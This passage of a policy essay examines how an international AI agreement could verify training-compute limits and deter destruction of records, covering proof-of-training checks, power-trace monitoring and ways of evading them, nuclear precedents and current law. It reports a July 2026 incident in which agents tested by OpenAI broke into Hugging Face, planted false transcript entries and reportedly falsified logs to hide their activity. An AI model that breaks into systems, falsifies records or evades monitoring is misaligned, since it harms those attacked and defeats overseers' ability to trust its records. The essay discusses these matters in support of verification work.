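- **Inventing snapshots in between.** Blending the weights on either side of the join hid the jump, but the blended snapshots did not show the memorisation that real training leaves.
- **Hiding extra data.** The model trained on undeclared data as well as the declared data. The memorisation check missed this, because inspectors cannot test for data they do not have. Repeating that stretch of training exposed it, even when the hidden data was only 5% extra and came from a different source.
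- **Skipping declared data.** The memorisation check gave a close upper estimate of how much data the developer had left out.

Hidden data is the most serious of these for an agreement on compute, because training on it uses extra computing. Suppose the 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP run has 100 equal segments and inspectors repeat ten at random. If the developer hid data in 20 segments, the inspectors have about a 90% chance of repeating at least one of those. If it hid data in only one, the chance is 10%. Repeating ten segments would take 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is what 1,000 of the developer's chips could do in the whole 90 days. Inspectors can look for unusually large changes in the weights to decide which segments to repeat, but Choi and colleagues concede that this would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

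The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The developer cannot commit to that data beforehand, because it does not exist until training is under way. This gap was limited in 2023 but has become large because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The experiments were also tiny. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. The run in the example took nearly five million times as much.

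### Accounting for all the chips

The 2023 papers mainly tested whether a declared run was genuine. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that inspectors would also need to confirm that the declared uses of the chips were accurate and met the rules, that the known data centres had done no large undeclared work, and that the developer had no hidden data centres. A failure on any one of these checks would allow a violation to go undetected.

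Baker and colleagues described six largely separate ways to gather the evidence. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Staff might reveal a violation even after a company had deleted its files, although Baker and colleagues could not say how reliably.

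To look for undeclared work, inspectors could calculate how much chip time the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

The developer in the example used 21.6 million chip-hours. If it declares all of its work honestly, but the inspectors think that good software would have reached 50% utilisation instead of 40%, they can account for only 17.3 million chip-hours. The remaining 4.3 million would be enough for a hidden run of almost 8 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest that detailed power measurements could reduce such errors.

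In most large training runs, the chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detects training by following this rhythm, even as it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that an operator had declared as inference (the use of a finished model), with a false alarm rate of 1%. It needed a meter that took two readings a second.

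Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the method. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, an operator who varied the work this way also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model.

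*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used real recordings of the electric current that feeds a chip. Its check learned what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else. It caught every group of evasion attempts and raised no false alarms on inference recorded on the test day. But the recordings were small, and frontier training spreads over many chips and machines. Another score in the study could not distinguish hidden training from honest training or from work unrelated to AI.

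Power records would help if the developer in the example claimed to have done no training at all. They would be much less useful for distinguishing one run from ten, because permitted training also produces a regular pattern of power use. Inspectors would still need the snapshots and transcripts for that.

### What developers and researchers have built

Some of the components already exist. According to Baker and colleagues, Nvidia, Google and other chip designers have built or announced Confidential Computing, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing each other the data. The UK's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot of safety tests with Anthropic, an AI developer. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. They also wrote that many of the technologies in their plan did not exist yet or had not faced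 serious attempts to defeat them.

Record-keeping software exists on a small scale. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype that runs a training job, then signs and hashes a record of the data, settings and finished model. Anyone with the files can check whether they have changed since. The prototype shows that automatic records are practical for simple models that handle tables and images, but it doesn't show that they would work for a frontier model.

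A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed, so if a developer writes a false log and hashes it, the hash will still match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore separates whether stored data has been altered from whether the computation was done correctly. Its system, AFTUNE, first compares hashes and then repeats parts of the computation in a protected area of a processor. The client chooses these parts after the training has finished. The system is mainly for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which takes far less compute than training a large model from scratch.

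Repeating the computation is hard because small numerical differences between machines build up. *OVIG* (2026) reports that exact repetition is difficult in training systems built for speed and can raise costs. Its method compares gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) and allows for a measured amount of harmless variation.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, could in principle replace the repetition. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its finished weights before an auditor chooses the test material, so the developer cannot adjust the model to pass. For the parts of the calculation that the method covers, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

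Liang and colleagues achieved this speed by checking only the claimed result of training, since they consider the whole process too computationally demanding to prove for large models. Because the proof covers only the result, the computation it requires does not depend on how long the training lasted, and the proof would not by itself show whether a developer had used 3 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

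### A reconstruction from retained records

After an incident in 2026, outside investigators could work from a developer's real records, though these concerned the behaviour of AI agents, not the compute used in training. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days in total, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did.

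The investigators worked from two main sets of records. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from a software storage area that the agents had used as a message board. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them, and estimated that the transcripts contained slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board.

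METR names several gaps:

- Some agents had communicated in places that the copy did not cover.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the systems the agents ran on had reset.
- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. METR had to estimate these, and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Those that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better disguised ones.
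- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then agents had gained enough control over the storage system that they could have altered messages, although METR thought this unlikely.

METR also could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it asked for data and OpenAI chose what to supply. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, then added a much larger set after METR pointed out the limits of the first. The investigation therefore depended on OpenAI's cooperation. It also depended on AI agents that METR considered unreliable, because there was too much material to read without their help.

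### Where the comparison with reactor fuel fails

The AI papers make their own nuclear comparisons. Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. He also suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework when they listed what inspectors must verify. The comparison with the Yongbyon fuel is more specific, and it fails in several ways.

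Digital records are easier to preserve than the fuel rods, which could not be copied. A developer can copy a whole transcript and store the copy elsewhere without interrupting its work. It can also commit to the order of its data before training, which would be like recording every rod's position in a form that nobody could later alter. Delay also does less harm, because an intact file does not decay. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely until better methods of analysis exist, which might deter a developer that could fool today's tests.

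But a commitment does not preserve the file itself. If a developer deletes every copy of a snapshot, the hash still shows that the snapshot existed, but nobody can recover the weights from the hash. Inspectors would know that evidence was missing without knowing what it would have shown.

Digital records are also easier to fabricate. North Korea could have falsified its operating logs, but not the mix of isotopes in thousands of used rods. A training transcript consists entirely of files that the developer can rewrite. The main protection is the amount of compute a convincing forgery would take, but Shavit warned that a determined developer might use more compute on the forgery than on the original run.

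Computing may leave nothing comparable to the reactor's graphite, which recorded total neutron exposure whether or not anyone kept a log. A chip's memory changes with every training step. Chips wear with use, but the wear would at best suggest how long a chip had worked, not which model it had trained. The finished model is more like the reactor's fuel, since it contains traces of its training data. But a developer can delete the model, or hide a copy on a few storage drives and claim to have deleted it.

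Commitments also provide no evidence about the period before they were made. When North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, its reactor had already run for six years. An AI agreement would face a similar problem, because developers have already trained many large models on chips that logged no hashes for inspectors. A developer could hash all its old transcripts on the agreement's first day, and inspectors could then detect any later change, but they could not tell from the hashes whether the developer had altered the transcripts the day before.

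## Rules that would deter the destruction of compute records

A developer or government that has broken a limit on training compute can keep its records and risk exposure, or delete them and risk a penalty for the deletion. An agreement deters deletion if the violator expects to be worse off deleting the records than keeping them.

### When destroying records pays

Let q be the chance that intact records would prove the violation, and r the chance that other evidence would prove it without them. V is the cost to the violator of a proven violation, and D is the penalty for destroying records. A violator that keeps its records expects to lose qV, and one that destroys them expects to lose rV + D. Destruction therefore pays when:

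D < (q − r) × V

Suppose q = 0.9, r = 0.2 and V = 100, in arbitrary units. A violator loses 90 on average by keeping the records and 20 plus the penalty by destroying them, so any penalty below 70 is too small to deter destruction. With no penalty, the violation itself also becomes more attractive, because a party that valued an illegal training run at 50 would accept an expected loss of 20 but not one of 90.

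The calculation assumes that inspectors always notice the destruction. The table shows how the smallest sufficient penalty changes with what inspectors can find out.

| What inspectors can do | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|
| Always notice missing records, with r = 0.2 | 70 |
| Notice missing records half the time, with r = 0.2 | 140 |
| Always notice missing records, with r = 0.5 | 40 |
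| Consult a complete copy of their own, so that r = q | 0 |

Governments are unlikely to accept a penalty of 140, which is more than the penalty for a proven violation. Better detection and more outside evidence are therefore at least as useful as harsher punishment. North Korea faced almost no penalty for unloading its reactor in 1994, losing little more than some technical aid.

V is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate because it depends on whether other governments would punish a proven violation. A state that expected no punishment would have little reason to hide its records, but also little reason to respect the limit.

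### Records lost by accident

A penalty for missing records can also fall on parties that have done nothing wrong. If the penalty is 70 and an innocent party has a 5% chance of losing its records by accident, its expected penalty is 3.5. Keeping a second copy elsewhere, with its own 5% chance of loss, cuts the chance of losing both to 0.25% and the expected penalty to less than 0.2. This works only if the same fire or cyberattack can't destroy both copies.

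An agreement could excuse accidents, but violators would then falsely claim them. Suppose inspectors accept 90% of honest claims and 30% of false ones. The penalty must rise to 100 to deter a violator that has a 30% chance of escaping it, but an innocent party's expected penalty falls to 0.5. If inspectors accepted honest and false claims equally often, the excuse would not help, because the increase in the penalty needed to deter violators would cancel the innocent party's benefit from being excused.

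Real cases can be hard to judge. In June 2021 an explosion damaged an Iranian workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran blamed sabotage. The blast destroyed one of the IAEA's cameras, and when Iran later showed inspectors the remains, the storage unit with the recordings was missing. The attack could explain the broken camera, but inspectors could not tell what had happened to the recordings.

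### South Africa and Iran

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. It admitted to the programme only in 1993, after destroying most of the weapon designs. But operating records from the plant that enriched the uranium survived. The IAEA used them to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have produced, and found the estimate consistent with the declared stock. The records were valuable to South Africa because it wanted other countries to believe that it had given up everything. It also let inspectors visit sites they had not expected to see, which North Korea never did.

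Iran cut back IAEA monitoring in stages. From February 2021 it let cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear deal keep running but withheld the recordings, promising to release them if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised it over unexplained uranium traces, Iran removed 27 of the cameras. The IAEA lost its "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made. New cameras could record later production but not recover what had been missed. Iran argued that it had accepted the cameras voluntarily and could therefore remove them, which resembles North Korea's claim that it could choose which inspections to accept.

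Iran and South Africa wanted different things, so better rules might not have made Iran behave as South Africa did. But Iran was able to withhold the recordings because it held them, and an agreement can specify in advance who holds the evidence.

### Preservation from signature

North Korea's duty to keep operating records began only when its safeguards agreement took effect, more than six years after it joined the NPT. An AI agreement could avoid such a gap by requiring each party to preserve its records from the day it signs. Each party would also hand over, at signing, a list of its existing records and a hash of each file.

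International law already gives some protection, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state that has signed a treaty from defeating its purpose before it takes effect. But a government could argue for years about whether deleting job logs does that. An explicit list of the logs, snapshots, data and power records to be preserved would leave less to argue about. It would also avoid the weakness of the Agreed Framework, which did not state the duty to preserve evidence.

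Even so, a party could delete its records the day before signing without breaking any rule. Governments could agree to stop deleting records when talks begin, but a government that expects the talks to fail will not want to commit to this. An amnesty for training completed before signature would remove much of the motive for deletion. If old violations carry no penalty, V is zero for those runs, and in the model a party gains nothing by hiding them. Other parties would have to accept that whoever had trained the largest AI systems could keep them.

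### Copies and commitments outside the party's control

Lodging a file's hash with inspectors strengthens D, because it lets them detect that the file is missing, but it does not change r. Keeping a complete copy outside the party's control raises r towards q, so deleting the original achieves little.

Governments will resist handing over a snapshot of a leading model's weights, because whoever holds the weights has the model. An encrypted copy is easier to accept. The developer could split the key among itself, the inspectors and a third country, so that any two of them could open the file together but none could alone. If the developer alone held the key, it could destroy the record by losing the key, and the agreement would have to treat a refusal to supply the key as destruction.

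The copy could instead stay in the party's country under joint seals. This would protect secrets better, but the government could break the seals, as North Korea did in December 2002. Inspectors would know at once, but they would lose the evidence unless they had another copy.

### Notice and a halt before wiping

North Korea gave about two weeks' notice before it began to unload the reactor, and the unloading took about a month. A developer can erase a storage system in minutes, so inspectors need notice before the erasure starts. The rule would require a party to announce plans to wipe, sell or scrap listed equipment, and to wait until inspectors had copied the relevant records. An unannounced wipe would then be a violation, and nobody would have to prove why it happened.

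Data centres constantly replace failed drives and overwrite chip memory. The rule would be unworkable if it covered all of this, but it could be limited to the listed records and to chips that store hashes for inspectors, as in Shavit's scheme. Inspectors would also have to know which chips exist and where they are, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating chips as a separate verification problem.

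A halt also lets inspectors delay a company's business, so they should have a deadline. If they had not come by then, the owner could proceed. Leaving 1,000 chips idle for ten days would cost $480,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. In an emergency, such as an intrusion that is still spreading, the operator could first isolate the machines, then copy their data before cleaning them.

### A presumption against the party that destroys records

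Courts have long drawn conclusions against people who withhold or destroy evidence, a practice called adverse inference. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. When the goldsmith did not produce them in court, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

Modern courts are more careful not to punish accidental losses as if they were deliberate. Under the American federal rules, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The judge can order only milder remedies for carelessness.

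The doctrine is much weaker between states. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain could not obtain direct proof of who had known about mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference because Albania controlled the area, but said the inference must leave no room for reasonable doubt. Britain also refused to hand over naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from this. In 2007 the Court declined to order Serbia to supply unredacted defence documents that Bosnia wanted for its genocide case. The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

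An AI agreement would therefore have to state what inference to draw when records are destroyed. One precedent is the World Trade Organization's subsidies agreement, under which panels are to draw adverse inferences when a government does not cooperate in certain disputes. Nuclear safeguards agreements have a milder rule. Under Article 19 of North Korea's agreement, the IAEA's Board could refer the country to the Security Council if the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The Board could do so without proving a diversion, but it did not presume that one had occurred.

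A full presumption would treat a party that destroyed records as having broken the limit, unless it could show otherwise. In the model, the party would then lose 100 by destroying the records and 90 by keeping them. Keeping them would still be the better choice for any q below 1, so the negotiators would not need to estimate q or r. But a political body might not apply the presumption every time. If p is the chance that it does, a party that destroys records loses 20 + 80p, which reaches 90 only when p is 0.875. The body would have to apply the presumption in at least seven cases out of eight, and a veto could easily prevent that.

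The presumption could also apply to the size of the violation. In the earlier example of one illegal run or ten permitted ones, inspectors who found the job logs and snapshots missing would count all the compute as one illegal run, much as the jury assumed the finest stones. The party should be allowed to rebut this with backup copies, network records or staff testimony, because a rival could otherwise make it look guilty by hacking its storage and destroying the records.

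### Penalties fixed in advance

In May 1994 diplomats negotiated the response to the unloading while it was under way. An agreement could instead set in advance the penalty for each kind of record destruction and the date the penalty would start.

The Security Council tried something similar with Iran. Its resolution endorsing the 2015 nuclear deal provided that earlier UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed that this was lawful. The procedure prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it was not used until more than three years after Iran had removed the cameras, because a government still had to decide to complain. Fixed penalties can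 also be too harsh for a minor lapse, and governments may refuse to sign an agreement that contains them.

The penalty must also be something the party does not already suffer. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, which would otherwise be an obvious penalty for AI. It tightened the restrictions again on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in the same report that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy. A threat to withhold those chips would therefore deter China less than a promise to relax the restrictions for as long as its records stayed intact.

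Finally, the duty to preserve records should survive withdrawal from the agreement. Otherwise a party could withdraw and then delete its records. North Korea argued that its safeguards duties had lapsed because of its withdrawal from the NPT, even though that withdrawal was suspended.

### Secrecy, cost and security

Governments are most likely to object on grounds of secrecy. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said even a channel for reporting AI incidents would last only if it protected sensitive information, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Hashes would help protect it, as would the cryptographic methods for confidential audits that Baker and colleagues point to. South Africa's case suggests inspectors may not need every secret, since they could check its uranium without the bomb designs. The comparison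 is limited, because anyone who repeats a stretch of training needs the data, code and weights.

Cost is a weaker objection. At an assumed 14 bytes per parameter, a full snapshot of a trillion-parameter model, including the values needed to resume training, would take 14 terabytes. A hundred snapshots would fill 1,400 terabytes, and storing them for ten years would cost $1.4 million at an assumed $100 per terabyte per year. The 21.6 million chip-hours in the earlier example would cost about $43 million at $2 each, so storage would add about 3%, or about 10% with two further copies. Staff, security and the larger records from reinforcement learning would add more.

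The security objection is harder to answer. A thief could steal any stored snapshot, and governments may especially want to delete a model that was trained in violation of an agreement. Inspectors could finish their tests and then supervise the deletion, keeping the hashes and some fragments of the weights. The fragments could still link a chip to a training run, but nobody could run the model from them. However, anyone who later doubted the tests could not repeat them in full.

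AI systems may also tamper with records. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An agreement would have to hold developers responsible for records their agents delete, because otherwise any violator could blame an agent. Developers could protect themselves by sending logs to storage that accepts new entries but prevents anyone on the training system from changing old ones.

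### Record-keeping in current AI law

Current laws mostly require developers to keep documents about safety, and only the European Union's AI Act explicitly requires them to document training compute. The developer of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation that includes the compute used, the training time and the energy consumption, and give it to regulators on request. The Act sets no retention period for the developer itself, but a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there to keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for signatories to keep their documentation for the same period. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

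The Act's better-known rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, require technical documents to be kept for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. These rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the logs record how a system is used, not how its developer trained it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes a narrower duty, requiring a developer that redacts parts of a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. The bill sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but its listed violations do not include failing to keep that version. They do include breaching the developer's own published safety framework, so a developer that promised in its framework to keep training records could be fined for failing to do so.

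The California law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total, so a developer can't avoid the law by training one model in ten stages. But it doesn't require anyone to keep the job logs and snapshots that would show the stages belonged together. Its whistleblower protections could raise r, but they cover employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer asked to delete a log.

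New York's RAISE Act has the same five-year rule for unredacted versions, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

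| Law | What developers must keep | For how long | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, including total training compute | Ten years for an EU representative's copy | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Full versions of redacted safety documents | Five years | $1 million, though not clearly for failing to keep records |
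| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Full versions of redacted safety documents | Five years | $1 million, then $3 million |

Stricter versions of the AI safety laws in California and New York failed. The California Legislature's 2024 bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to keep their full safety protocol, with dated revisions, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act required annual outside audits and set the same retention period for the audit reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final law dropped the audits, according to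 MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

None of these laws would do much to deter destruction of the evidence in the one-run-or-ten example. The EU requires a compute total, which is consistent with either one run or ten. The smallest run that California covers uses about 10^26 operations, which cost about $140 million in chip time at the prices assumed above. A $1 million fine is less than 1% of that.

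### International talks up to December 2026

No international AI agreement requires governments to preserve compute records for inspectors. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its members to document systems that could significantly affect human rights. It sets no retention period, and members need not apply it to national security.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to keep talking and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Specialists told VOA that they expected notification of incidents, not comprehensive rules. Triolo said each government would first need a domestic system that required its companies to report incidents. Such a system could also require companies to save evidence of incidents, although neither government has publicly proposed this. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in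 *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said in November the two countries also expected to exchange practices for testing models before release.

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global AI regulation at the summit there, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, however, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Logs of who authorised an operation would be the natural evidence,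 and each government would hold its own logs.

Talks at the United Nations are at an earlier stage. At a summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. He wanted "credible, independent oversight mechanisms", according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. Governments could punish the destruction of records by excluding offenders from a large market, which would not require a Security Council vote, but the Call's supporters would first have to agree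 on a duty to keep records.

The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December 2026, ahead of a global dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their governments could agree not to destroy compute records before they settle any limit on compute, because neither would have to show the other any files.
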